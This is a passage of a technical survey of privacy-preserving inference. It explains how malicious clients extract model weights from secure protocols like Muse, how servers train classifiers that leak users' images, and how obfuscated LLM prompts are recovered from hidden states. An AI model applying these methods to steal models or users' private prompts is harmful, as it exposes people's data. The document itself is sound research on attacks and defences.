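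But Bicoptor's helper can recover the number itself, as Xu, Li and Hu showed in *Breaking Bicoptor from S&P 2023 Based on Practical Secret Recovery Attack*. The other two parties send it both shares of several values derived from the hidden number, in random order. To disguise each value, they multiply both of its shares by the same random factor, which hides the size of the shares but preserves their ratio. If the shares are 12 and 5, for example, the helper might see 36 and 15, which have the same ratio. The real protocol works modulo $2^{64}$, where the same relation holds as an equation. The helper also knows that the hidden number lies between about −8,000 and 8,000 in the recommended settings, so it can test every possibility. A faster method, based on lattices of three or four dimensions, recovered the number within one second on a personal computer.

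Like sign tests, the step that shortens numbers can be a weak point. Products of fractional numbers have too many digits, so protocols have to shorten them. *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference* (2023) reports a hidden security problem in many of the protocols whose shortening step introduces a small random error.

### A client that shifts its shares

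SCSDF and Bicoptor did not achieve the security their designers claimed. Widely cited two-party protocols such as Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2 have a different problem, which Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) described in *Muse*. These protocols protect the model only from clients that follow the rules, and a company that sells predictions has little reason to expect every customer to follow them. Lehmkuhl and colleagues note in their slides that one server may have many clients, who have different motives and can easily remain anonymous.

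In the tiny network, the client holds the share 52 before the ReLU step. If it enters 72 instead, the hidden value becomes $-7+20=13$, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. The client then subtracts 20 from its share of the result, which restores −7. The server can't detect this because it sees only ciphertexts. The output is $3\cdot(-7)+9=-12$ instead of 9.

The client has removed ReLU from the network, and the rest is linear:

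$$3(2x-15)+9=6x-36 .$$

An honest client would get the answer 9 for every input up to 7, which reveals almost nothing about the first layer. The dishonest client finds the slope and the constant from two queries. It can also separate the layers by pushing the hidden value far below zero, so that ReLU returns 0, and then adding a number of its choice to its share of that 0. The last layer returns 9 when the client adds 0 and 12 when it adds 1, so the layer's weight is 3.

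The attack by Lehmkuhl and colleagues needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best extraction attack that uses only ordinary queries (the lower figure is 24 in their slides). The number of queries it needs depends on how many weights the network has, not on its depth.

This attack also recovers the weights themselves, which no attack that sees only the network's answers can do. The tiny network gives the same answers as $\mathrm{ReLU}(6x-45)+9$, so nobody can tell from those answers which version the server uses. Encrypted inference thus protects the client's data but can leave the model less safe than an ordinary prediction service would.

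### When the client sees only a label

The attack in *Muse* uses the scores that the network gives to each class, but Chen and Fan showed that a client can still attack a server that returns only the winning label. The attacker first finds a setting in which two classes are tied, so that even a tiny change decides the label. It then shifts one hidden value and checks whether the tie holds. If the value before ReLU is −7, adding 5 has no effect, because ReLU still returns 0, but adding 8 makes the result positive and almost certainly breaks the tie. The attacker can therefore recover the −7 by finding the shift at which the tie starts to break.

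Chen and Fan tested this attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. They needed an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, and the recovered weights had an average relative error of about 0.004 percent. Copying the whole network would therefore take about 536 million queries, or 17 years at one per second. An attacker could divide the work among many accounts because the method recovers each layer independently. The test used a PyTorch model and apparently not a complete encrypted protocol, so it doesn't show how long the attack would take in practice.

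Chen and Fan's comparison with other kinds of attack puts these numbers in perspective:

| Attack | What the client sees | What it obtains | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an imitation | Labels | A model with similar answers | Below 1 |
| Best ordinary extraction, 2020 | Class scores | An equivalent network | About 200 |
| Lehmkuhl and colleagues | Class scores | The weights | $1/n_c$ |
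| Chen and Fan | Labels | The weights | About 50 |

Here $n_c$ appears to be the number of classes, since each query returns one score per class. With ten classes, the table implies a 2,000-fold advantage over ordinary extraction. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report a maximum of 312-fold, so the table's round figures are only a rough guide.

An attacker who only wants a model that gives similar answers can train an imitation with far fewer queries, without breaking the protocol. The exact weights matter more to an attacker who wants to look for traces of the training data or construct inputs that fool the model.

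Shuffling the hidden values before each exchange makes the attack harder only by a constant factor, according to Chen and Fan. Running the whole network under homomorphic encryption or inside one garbled circuit would work better, because the client would never hold shares of the intermediate values. But it would be slower, which is why designers split the computation.

### Checking the client's shares

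*Muse* is also the name of the protocol that Lehmkuhl and colleagues built to stop their attack. It attaches a message authentication code, a tag used to detect tampering, to the client's shares. The server picks a secret number $\mu$, and for each hidden value $y$ the parties also hold shares of $\mu y$. A client that shifts $y$ by 20 must shift the tag by $20\mu$, which it cannot calculate without knowing $\mu$. If $\mu$ is a random 44-bit number, a guess has about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of succeeding. The client can evaluate the garbled circuit for ReLU only if its share passes the check.

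While the client waits for a prediction, *Muse* takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as the equivalent protocol for honest-but-curious clients and sends 1.4 times as much data. It is 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that withstand malicious clients. However, most of the extra work comes in a preparation phase, before the client submits its input. On their slides, Lehmkuhl and colleagues acknowledge a 20-fold communication overhead in that phase. In *CRISP*, Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) report that *Muse* needs about 15 times the total resources of Delphi, the protocol it builds on. A company whose computers are idle overnight might accept this, but one with a constant stream of new clients would find it harder.

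Later protocols reduced the computation and communication required. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) redesigned the ReLU step, which Fang and colleagues say made computing at least four times more efficient and cut communication by a factor of more than 28. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) then made the weighted sums 17.4 times faster, and comes with a proof of security against a malicious client and an honest-but-curious server.

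Fang and colleagues also found that reusing a garbled circuit for many inputs to save time could undo SIMC's protection. Inside a garbled circuit, random labels stand for the zeros and ones, and SIMC adds a marker to each label that shows the client which ciphertext to open. If the circuit were reused, the client would see the same markers repeatedly and could work out what they mean. It would then know the values entering and leaving each ReLU step, and could calculate the weights between these steps by linear regression. In a test on one layer of a seven-layer network, the mean squared error of the recovered weights stayed below 0.0001. SIMC's proof covers only the basic protocol, which this attack does not break.

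*CRISP* replaces the garbled circuits with function secret sharing, in which each party holds a share of the function and evaluates it on a masked input that both can see. CKKS can encrypt complex numbers, but machine-learning systems usually leave the imaginary part empty. *CRISP* puts the tag there, so one encrypted multiplication processes both the value and its tag. Fang and colleagues report up to 94 percent less communication and up to 43 percent less delay than with SIMC. Before each prediction, however, the two parties need new matching random keys. Either a semi-trusted dealer generates them, which brings a third party back into the protocol, or the client and server run a slower preparation protocol.

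*Muse*, SIMC and *CRISP* all assume that the server follows the protocol. *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, considers a server that cheats, for example by answering with a low-quality model. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) examines services in which a third company, separate from the client and the model's owner, runs the model on homomorphically encrypted data. Sperling and Kulkarni describe a "Silver Platter" attack that steals the model in this arrangement, and they call it completely undetectable. Tags like those in *Muse* would not help there, because the client sends only its encrypted input and holds no shares of the intermediate values for the tags to check.

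## Classifiers trained to hide the input in their output

Even if a protocol has no flaws and the server sees only a classifier's score for each class, those scores can reveal the input. The server usually supplies the classifier, so it controls what the scores contain. In *Vicious Classifiers*, Malekzadeh and Gündüz (2022) trained classifiers whose scores identify the correct label and also let the server reconstruct the user's image.

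The attack works only if the server can read the scores. Functional encryption (FE) lets it do so by design, while homomorphic systems such as *PRICE* let the data owner decide whether to share the result. But owners often have to share it. Malekzadeh and Gündüz mention age and identity checks, where the server needs the result before it lets somebody open an account or pay. A server can also give good reasons for wanting the scores and not just the label, since they show which classes came second and third and how uncertain the model is, and help to detect unusual or manipulated inputs.

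### Two facts in one number

An earlier paper showed how a score can carry one extra fact. Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, begin with a model that contains two classifiers. Say that the first recognises smiles and answers $y=0$ or $1$, while the second recognises a private attribute and answers $s=0$ or $1$. The model reports

$$0.8\,y+0.2\,s$$

as the probability of a smile. The only possible outputs are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Anything above 0.5 means a smile, so the smile detector is as accurate as before. But the server can also tell that people who score 0.2 or 1 have the private attribute.

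A user who inspected this model would find the second classifier. The team therefore also trained single networks of an ordinary design to give confident answers for people without the attribute and hesitant ones for people with it. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 both mean "smiling", but they differ in confidence. In this way, the score of a smile detector secretly revealed whether a person was white. Ordinary classifiers gave away little about such unrelated attributes in their final scores. (The values from which Ryffel and colleagues read off a digit's font were intermediate ones.)

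### Training a classifier and a decoder together

To recover a whole image, the server trains two networks at once. The classifier $F$ turns an image $x$ into scores, and the decoder $G$ tries to turn the scores back into the image. The user receives only the classifier. Its training minimises

$$\beta_C\,L_C+\beta_R\,L_R ,$$

where $L_C$ is the error in predicting the label and $L_R$ measures how far the decoder's picture $G(F(x))$ is from $x$. The decoder's training minimises $L_R$ alone. Ryffel and colleagues subtracted the attacker's error in their adversarial training to make the attacker's task harder. Here the server adds it, which makes its own task easier.

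The two goals can coexist because the label depends only on which score is the largest. As long as the right class has the highest score, the other scores can take almost any values. The goals still conflict because the scores can hold only limited information, and the ratio $\beta_R/\beta_C$ determines how much accuracy the server gives up for a better reconstruction. An uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits, while ten scores stored as 32-bit numbers hold only 320. The decoder has to fill in the rest from what such images usually look like.

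Malekzadeh and Gündüz acknowledge that *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* introduced this joint training in 2019. In that paper, joint training on a classifier that recognises the faces of 530 people cut the reconstruction error from 0.107 to 0.0085 and lowered accuracy from 78.3 to 76.8 percent. However, an attacker who left the classifier unchanged and trained the inversion network on additional faces from another collection reached an error of 0.0083 with no loss of accuracy. The server may therefore not need to tamper with a classifier that releases hundreds of scores.

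### What the decoder recovered

Malekzadeh and Gündüz tested the attack on six image collections, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs), TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes), and CelebA (celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling"). The table shows the results for raw scores when reconstruction had three times the weight of classification. "Honest" classifiers were trained only to classify.

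| Dataset | Number of scores | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, vicious | PSNR | SSIM | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.54% | 99.52% | 22.4 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 94.33% | 94.24% | 20.9 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.86% | 90.84% | 15.6 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 68.13% | 64.57% | 18.5 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 46.96% | 42.71% | 19.0 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
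| CelebA | 40 | 88.43% | 86.41% | 19.6 | 0.84 | 1.29 |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the mean squared error in decibels, and higher values indicate a closer copy. At 20 decibels the typical error per pixel is 10 percent of the brightness range, and at 15.6 it is about 17 percent.

The attack caused almost no loss of accuracy on digits and clothing. For CIFAR-10, ten output scores were too few to reconstruct a photograph well. Classifiers with more classes allowed better reconstructions but lost more accuracy. On TinyImageNet, weighting reconstruction and accuracy equally lowered accuracy by one percentage point and gave an SSIM of 0.47. Weighting reconstruction five times as heavily as accuracy raised the SSIM to 0.77 but lowered accuracy by more than nine points. Users could easily overlook a loss of a few points because they rarely know how accurate the classifier would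 have been without the attack.

How much of this leakage the malicious training caused is less clear. The paper lists a PSNR and SSIM of zero for honest classifiers, but in its training procedure, setting the reconstruction weight to zero also stops the decoder from learning, so these zeros do not show that honest scores reveal nothing. A fair comparison would train a separate decoder on the honest classifier's scores. Carpov and colleagues did this with ten values from ordinary digit classifiers and could make out individual handwriting.

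The last column of the table has a more useful baseline. Malekzadeh and Gündüz define the reconstruction risk as the average of

$$\frac{d(x,\mu)}{d(x,\tilde x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average image and $\tilde x$ is the reconstruction. A decoder that always returned the average image would score exactly 1. The distance $d$, called the Mahalanobis distance, compares each deviation with how much images normally vary in that respect. The measure gives more weight to unusual images, since a copy of a rare image is more likely to identify its owner. By this standard, the CIFAR-10 reconstructions were barely better than the average picture. The standard is strict, though. Photographs vary little in their fine detail, so errors there count heavily, and a blurred but recognisable copy can score close to 1.

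The SSIM for the portraits needs a baseline, because it was already 0.52 with a single score, when the risk was only 1.002 and the decoder was producing little more than an average face. The SSIM rose to 0.65 with five scores, 0.71 with ten, 0.77 with twenty and 0.84 with all forty. Malekzadeh and Gündüz consider the attack meaningful from about ten to twenty scores. They describe the reconstructed images as very similar to the originals, but did not test whether a person or a program could recognise somebody from them. Honest answers about all forty attributes, which include hair colour, glasses and beard, would also describe a face in some detail.

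### Raw scores and softmax outputs

Many classifiers apply softmax to their scores, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}} .$$

Softmax turns scores of 5, 2 and 0, for example, into about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. Applying it made the attack harder. On MNIST with equal weights, the SSIM fell from 0.92 with raw scores to 0.68 with softmax. Giving reconstruction five times the weight raised it to 0.90 without any loss of accuracy. On TinyImageNet, softmax lowered accuracy. A classifier that released raw scores was 45.98 percent accurate at a PSNR of 16.8, while one that released softmax outputs was 42.38 percent accurate at a similar PSNR of 17.2.

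Softmax probably protects users less than these results suggest. A server can recover the differences between the scores by taking the logarithms of the outputs. It cannot recover the scores themselves, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the outputs. In the example, the logarithms differ by 3 and 2, as the original scores do. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* reports better reconstructions after undoing softmax in this way. Malekzadeh and Gündüz gave their decoder the softmax outputs directly, so their results may understate what a server could recover. For yes-or-no attributes, classifiers use a related function, the sigmoid, which the server can reverse completely.

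### Why encryption does not prevent the attack

Malekzadeh and Gündüz did not run any encrypted computations, but a correct encryption scheme would deliver the same scores. Under the security proof, the server may learn $f(x)$, and it has chosen an $f$ whose output contains a rough copy of $x$.

Stronger protocols don't help either. A protocol that is secure against malicious parties still lets each party choose its own input, and the model is the server's input. A proof that the server ran the agreed computation would confirm only that it ran the vicious classifier. Users who run the model on their own phones are no safer. They may be able to read every weight, but the decoder that reconstructs their input from the scores stays with the server.

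### Releasing less of the output

Users can send the server only the winning label instead of the full output. Malekzadeh and Gündüz call the resulting privacy "perfect", apart from what the label itself reveals. This is nearly right, but a dishonest classifier could still hide a little information in its choice of label, for example in doubtful cases where a mistake would not stand out. Sending only the label would also prevent an honest server from seeing the runner-up classes or the model's confidence, and make it harder for the server to notice unusual inputs.

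Rounding is a compromise. Malekzadeh and Gündüz calculate that softmax outputs for $N$ classes, rounded to $q$ decimal places, can take

$$\binom{10^q+N-1}{N-1}$$

different values. The logarithm of this number to base 2 gives the maximum number of bits that one answer can carry:

| What the server receives | 10 classes | 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 3.3 bits | 7.6 bits |
| Softmax, one decimal place | 16.5 bits | 55 bits |
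| Softmax, two decimal places | 42 bits | 271 bits |
| Softmax, three decimal places | 71 bits | 772 bits |

Rounding to one decimal place turns the outputs in the softmax example into 0.9, 0 and 0, so taking logarithms no longer recovers the scores. Outputs with two decimal places can hold much more information, and their 42 bits are more than enough to single out one image in MNIST. The number of classes matters as much as the precision, so rounding protects users least when the classifier has many classes.

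Releasing only the largest few scores is a weaker restriction. In the 2019 experiments on faces, an inversion network that received the ten highest of an ordinary classifier's 530 scores still produced recognisable people, although it lost some individual detail and turned one side view into a frontal one.

Adding random noise to the scores also blurs the hidden message. Malekzadeh and Gündüz give the example of adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a score of 0.87652345. Noise this large would often change the label when two classes have similar scores. If a user submits the same photograph several times with fresh noise, the server can average out much of the noise. The paper does not measure how well rounding or noise would stop a vicious classifier. It rates raw scores as "fragile", softmax as "weak" and rounded outputs as "moderate" based on an informal analysis.

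### Testing the model

Restricting the output penalises honest servers too, so it would be better to identify the dishonest ones. Users could insist on a standard network design, which would rule out a model with a second classifier inside. This would not catch the vicious classifiers in these experiments, which were standard WideResNets with about nine million weights and differed from an honest model only in the values of those weights. The company would also have to disclose its model, and many companies use encrypted inference to avoid doing that.

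Another clue is that a classifier that hides extra information in its outputs tends to give less confident answers than an honest one. However, Malekzadeh and colleagues found that the server can make the classifier's answers look more confident by hiding slightly less information in them.

Malekzadeh and Gündüz propose a test based on how training works. An honest classifier should already be close to the best solution for its stated task, so a little more training on that task should hardly change its answers. A vicious classifier has settled on a compromise between two goals, and further training on only one of them should move it away. The tester trains the model on a few small batches of labelled examples and compares its scores before and after. The comparison uses cosine similarity $C$, which equals 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. The suspicion score is

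$$v=\frac{1-C}{2},$$

averaged over many test images, and the paper recommends trusting a model only if $v$ is at most 0.01. This allows very little change. If the scores for an image went from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), $C$ would be 0.976 and $v$ would be 0.012, just above the limit.

The test worked best on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where vicious models changed considerably after a few rounds of training. Honest models stayed close to a similarity of 1, except on CIFAR-10, where the similarity was around 0.98. This gives a $v$ of 0.01, which put the honest classifier right at the limit. A company that had stopped training too early, or had used somewhat different data, might also fail the test. The paper doesn't report how the test performs against a server that knows about it and trains its classifier to pass.

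Malekzadeh and Gündüz suggest that the test can work even when the model is hidden, as in encrypted computing. This is doubtful, because the tester has to retrain the model and therefore needs either its weights or the server's cooperation. An independent examiner with access to the weights could run the test, and Malekzadeh and Gündüz present it as an initial method for such an examiner. The server would then also have to prove that it still uses the examined model. In FE this proof is unnecessary, because the restricted key works only for the model that the health authority examined.

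## Language models run on obfuscated data

A large language model may have hundreds of billions of weights, far more than any classifier described so far, and it runs its whole network again for each token (roughly a word) it writes. People give these models symptoms, contracts and source code that they would not want the provider to read. Encryption could protect their prompts, but it is extremely slow at this scale. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing and takes about 8 minutes to produce a single token with the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA-7B. An answer of 100 tokens would take more than 13 hours. Many designers have therefore stopped trying to encrypt the whole computation. They let the server see the numbers it works on, but shuffle, mix or blur them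 first.

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, GPT-2, an older model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, turns "It is in the spirit" into the numbers 1026, 318, 287, 262 and 4437 (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025, *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*). The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each layer of the network transforms these lists, and the list a layer produces at a given position is the hidden state for that position.

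In most current models, information flows only forwards through the text. If $b_1,\dots,b_i$ are the embeddings of the first $i$ tokens, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $m$ is

$$h_i=f_{1\dots m}(b_1,\dots,b_i),$$

so it depends on its own token and all earlier ones but on none that follow. The step that brings in the earlier tokens is attention. All other steps treat each position separately.

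As in smaller networks, the nonlinear functions are the slowest part to compute under encryption. One of them is softmax, which attention uses to weight each earlier token. Protocols usually replace these functions with polynomials, which makes the model's answers worse and is still far slower than computing the original functions without encryption.

### Schemes that shuffle

Shuffling avoids this overhead because the server can compute these functions directly on the shuffled numbers. STIP, a scheme from 2024, rearranges a language model's weights to match its shuffled input, as Sueyoshi and colleagues did for their object detector. The model's developer gives the user a secret permutation and the server a rearranged copy of the weights. The user shuffles the numbers within each embedding and sends them to the server, which runs the model at ordinary speed.

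Centaur, from the same year, keeps more of the computation hidden. It uses secret sharing for most of the attention step, where STIP's permutations cancel out and expose unshuffled values. It reveals shuffled hidden states only for the nonlinear functions. PermLLM also combines secret sharing with shuffling. For softmax and normalisation, it shuffles the numbers within each hidden state, using a different order for each, and then shuffles the positions.

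For all three schemes, the designers argued that nobody could try every permutation. A hidden state in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model contains 4,096 numbers, and the number of ways to arrange them has about 13,000 digits.

### Matching hidden states to words

An attacker can recover prompts without finding the permutation. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) did so almost perfectly in *Hidden No More* by guessing the words and checking each guess with the model itself. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the attack.

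Suppose first that the server sees unshuffled hidden states and has the model's weights. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the server can find that token by running the model on each token in the vocabulary until one produces the observed values. The second hidden state then depends on only one unknown token, which the server can find the same way, and so on to the end of the prompt. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a prompt of $N$ tokens, this takes at most $VN$ trials instead of the $V^N$ needed to test whole prompts. Google's Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a 50-token prompt takes at most 12.8 million trials.

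Thomas and colleagues reduced this number by having a language model suggest likely next words. The attack then tried about 100 candidates per position on average, instead of 128,000, and took around two minutes to decode 50 tokens. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes small rounding differences, so the attack accepts a candidate whose values are close enough to the observed ones.

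Shuffling the numbers within a hidden state barely interferes with this method. Take a vocabulary of three tokens that produce the following hidden states at the start of a prompt:

| Token | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| flu | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 |
| cough | 0.7, −0.2, 0.5 |
| rash | −0.6, 0.3, 0.5 |

If the server sees 0.5, 0.7 and −0.2 in some secret order, it can sort them from smallest to largest and do the same with each candidate. Only "cough" gives −0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Shuffling the positions doesn't help much either. Exactly one hidden state depends on a single token, so that one must come first, exactly one depends on that token and one more, and the attacker can restore the order while decoding. (NeuraCrypt's shuffled image patches also gave away their order, though for a different reason.)

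The attack fails if different texts lead to nearly the same hidden state. To find out how often this happens, Thomas and colleagues tested 1,000 web texts, cut to at most 50 tokens, on six layers of each of two models. Without shuffling, they recovered every text word for word from Gemma-2-2B and at least 99.7 percent of texts from Llama-3.1-8B. With both kinds of shuffling, they still recovered at least 99.0 percent from Gemma and 97.6 percent from Llama. Small tests on texts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results. The few errors came mainly from line breaks, hyphens and accidentally repeated words, where the program settled too early on a likely but wrong token.

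### How far the three schemes are broken

The tests used hidden states that the researchers had shuffled themselves, not complete installations of STIP, Centaur or PermLLM. For STIP and Centaur, the one difference that matters is that both withhold the embedding table from the server, so the server can't immediately run the model on candidate tokens. Thomas and colleagues answer that many models reuse this table in their last layer, which the server has in shuffled form. If a model doesn't, the server can collect embeddings from the requests it receives.

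The case against PermLLM is less clear. Thomas and colleagues say that any party that receives the shuffled values can decode them. But *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) describes PermLLM as a protocol in which the user computes the nonlinear functions on the shuffled values. If so, the only party able to run the attack already knows the prompt. Belikov and Fedotov consider PermLLM secure for models with public weights, but too slow because of the messages it must exchange.

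STIP and Centaur also came with a theoretical argument based on distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. According to this argument, a shuffled hidden state reveals less about the input than a single weighted sum of its numbers would. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single sum may already reveal too much. Eighteen bits are enough to give each of Gemma's 256,000 tokens its own number, so one sufficiently precise value could in principle identify a token, just as one sum could single out a digit in MNIST. They also prove that a pair of quantities in which one reveals the other can have a lower distance correlation than a pair in which it does not. The argument also considers one embedding at a time, while the attack uses the way attention links each token to earlier ones.

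### Noise and split positions

If the attack depends on distinct hidden states, making them less distinct should stop it. Thomas and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B by adding random noise to the embeddings, placing a random embedding before the prompt, or storing the model's weights less precisely. They scored the recovered text with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the right order and equals 1 for a perfect copy. The table gives the highest score among the six layers and the model's performance on a general test relative to the unmodified version.

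| Change | Text recovered, not shuffled | Text recovered, shuffled | Model performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random embedding in front | 0.93 | 0.17–0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73–0.86 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71–0.84 | 92.2% |

Neither noise nor shuffling was enough by itself, but adding a little noise to shuffling kept the attack from recovering almost any of the text and did not measurably harm the model. The summary of *Hidden No More* omits this exception where it describes the attack as still effective against "various permutation and noise-based defenses". Thomas and colleagues suggest the combination might repair STIP and Centaur, but warn that an improved attack might defeat it.

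*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes their own defence, which divides the positions of a prompt among several servers. Only attention combines positions, so each server can do most of its work with the few hidden states it holds. Additional servers compute attention, each for one pair of position groups, so four groups for this step require 16 additional servers.

The gaps between a server's positions make guessing expensive. If a server holds only the hidden states at positions 3, 5 and 10, it must guess three tokens at once, then two, then five, for up to

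$$V^3+V^2+V^5$$

trials. For Gemma, the last term alone is about $10^{27}$. The server learns nothing from its hidden states about tokens after position 10, though it might guess a closing question mark. Thomas and colleagues doubt that any attacker could search gaps of three tokens. These figures are upper limits, because real text is much more predictable than a random string of tokens.

*Cascade* runs the ordinary model without approximations. Thomas and colleagues report that it is up to 100 times faster than multi-party computation and sends less than 1/150 as much data. They also found that it withstood two older attacks based on trained networks. But they offer no cryptographic guarantee, and the gaps in what each server sees disappear if the servers pool their positions.

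### Learning to read hidden states

*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) distinguishes three approaches to recovering prompts. Comparison attacks measure how far the observed values are from those of known tokens, and the attack in *Hidden No More* is an elaborate example. Optimisation attacks start from a guessed embedding and adjust it until the model produces hidden states close to the observed ones. Trained inversion uses networks like those of Carpov and colleagues, but to predict tokens instead of pixels.

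Luo and colleagues trained such networks to attack systems like Petals, in which volunteers share the work of running a large model. The user's computer runs the embeddings and the first few layers, and other people's computers run the rest. These systems send hidden states undisguised, so the attack does not test an obfuscation scheme, but it does show how much a participant can learn without knowing the weights of the layers on other machines.

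The attack by Luo and colleagues works because a hidden state depends on all tokens so far but mostly on the latest one. They compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer, the hidden states differed far more at the fourth word than at any later one. A fairly simple classifier can therefore predict each token from a single hidden state. The prompt's length doesn't matter, and a mistake at one word rarely affects the next.

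Luo and colleagues considered three attackers:

| Queries the attacker can make | Text the attacker has | Typical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Similar to the victim's prompts | Above 90% |
| Unlimited | From a different source | Above 90% |
| Limited | None | Mostly above 50% |

The attacker without text identifies the main words by finding the nearest known values, then uses a language model to fill in the rest. Luo and colleagues tested all three on Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5, GPT-2 and BERT. Early layers leaked more than later ones, probably because hidden states gradually absorb more of their context. The attack of Thomas and colleagues, which reruns the model for every guess, lost almost no accuracy in later layers.

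The result may also apply to *Cascade*. Splitting up the positions makes the missing tokens harder to guess, but each server still has complete hidden states for its own positions, and each state may reveal its latest token. Neither of the older attacks that Thomas and colleagues tried uses this kind of classifier.

### DeepInvert and nine obfuscation schemes

*DeepInvert*, from August 2026, attacks schemes in which the user's computer disguises the prompt before sending it. Huang and colleagues tested nine of them, some of which combine two techniques:

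| What the user's computer does | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Renumbers the vocabulary with a secret permutation | SentinelLMs, ObfusLM |
| Groups or mixes the embeddings of several tokens | Datamix, TextObfuscator, ObfusLM |
| Replaces tokens with similar ones at random | Santext, Custext |
| Adds random noise | DPNR, CAPE, DP-Forward, TextObfuscator |

The attacker knows the model's design and the obfuscation method, but not the user's secrets. It takes texts, which can come from an unrelated public collection, obfuscates them with made-up secrets, and trains a network to recover the originals. Earlier attacks stopped there and often failed, because the user's real secrets produce somewhat different values from the made-up ones.

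*DeepInvert* also trains on the disguised prompts the server has received, without access to the original text. It hides parts of a disguised prompt and trains the network to make the same predictions with and without them. Training alternates between this step and the attacker's own labelled examples, so the network gradually adapts to the real disguise. The server needs nothing from users beyond the prompts they already send, and it collects more of them the longer it operates.

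ObfusLM, published in 2025, was the most advanced scheme tested. The percentages below show how many tokens each attack recovered:

| Test against ObfusLM | Optimisation (TBS) | Earlier trained inversion (InvBert) | DeepInvert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 16.4% | 26.2% | 73.5% |
| Medical questions, Llama 3 8B | 21.6% | 45.7% | 80.4% |
| Sensitive tokens in the medical questions | 20.5% | 34.5% | 76.9% |

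The last row matters because many tokens are common words such as "the", which reveal little. *DeepInvert* recovered sensitive tokens almost as often as other tokens.

In one published example, the original text describes a 32-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department after three hours of severe nausea, vomiting, tremor and anxiety. The recovered text gets her age, sex, location and the duration right, as well as the name of an antidepressant she has taken, fluoxetine. But it changes nausea to diarrhoea, anxiety to depression, and a pulse of 132 to 110. Somebody who knew the woman could recognise her and learn about her treatment, but a doctor could not rely on the details. The errors are hard to spot because most of the text reads naturally.

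*DeepInvert* beat earlier attacks on most combinations of scheme and task, but some schemes that add noise limited what it could recover while still allowing the model to classify whole sentences, for example as positive or negative. For labelling individual words or generating text, Huang and colleagues found that schemes either preserved enough information for the attack or made the model nearly useless. This is plausible, since classifying a sentence as positive or negative requires little information about any particular word, while a good answer to a medical question may depend on a single word.

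### Disguising the model along with the prompt

Two proposals from March 2026 try to avoid this trade-off by undoing the disguise during the computation. Lin and colleagues, from ByteDance and Nanjing University, call their approach covariant obfuscation. It changes the prompt $x$ and the model's weights $\theta$ together, so that

$$\tilde f\big(\phi_X(x),\phi_\Theta(\theta)\big)\approx\phi_Y\big(f(x,\theta)\big).$$

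Here $\phi_X$, $\phi_\Theta$ and $\phi_Y$ disguise the prompt, the weights and the answer, and $\tilde f$ is the computation on the disguised data. The formula means that running the disguised model on a disguised prompt gives approximately the disguised form of the original model's answer to the original prompt.

In their system, AloePri, the client draws a secret permutation of the vocabulary and rearranges the model's embedding table and output layer to match. If the original model is public, a server could compare the two versions and recover the permutation. Belikov and Fedotov point out that STIP fails this way for public models. AloePri therefore also adds noise to the weights and multiplies them by secret matrices that largely cancel out when the model runs. The client uploads the disguised model once, then only has to renumber the tokens of each prompt and reverse the renumbering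 in the answer.

Lin and colleagues tested AloePri on several models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with 671 billion weights. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percent. The models ran about as fast as they do without protection, and AloePri works with standard serving software. In their comparison, several earlier obfuscation methods lost more than 30 percent of accuracy and still let attackers recover over half of the tokens.

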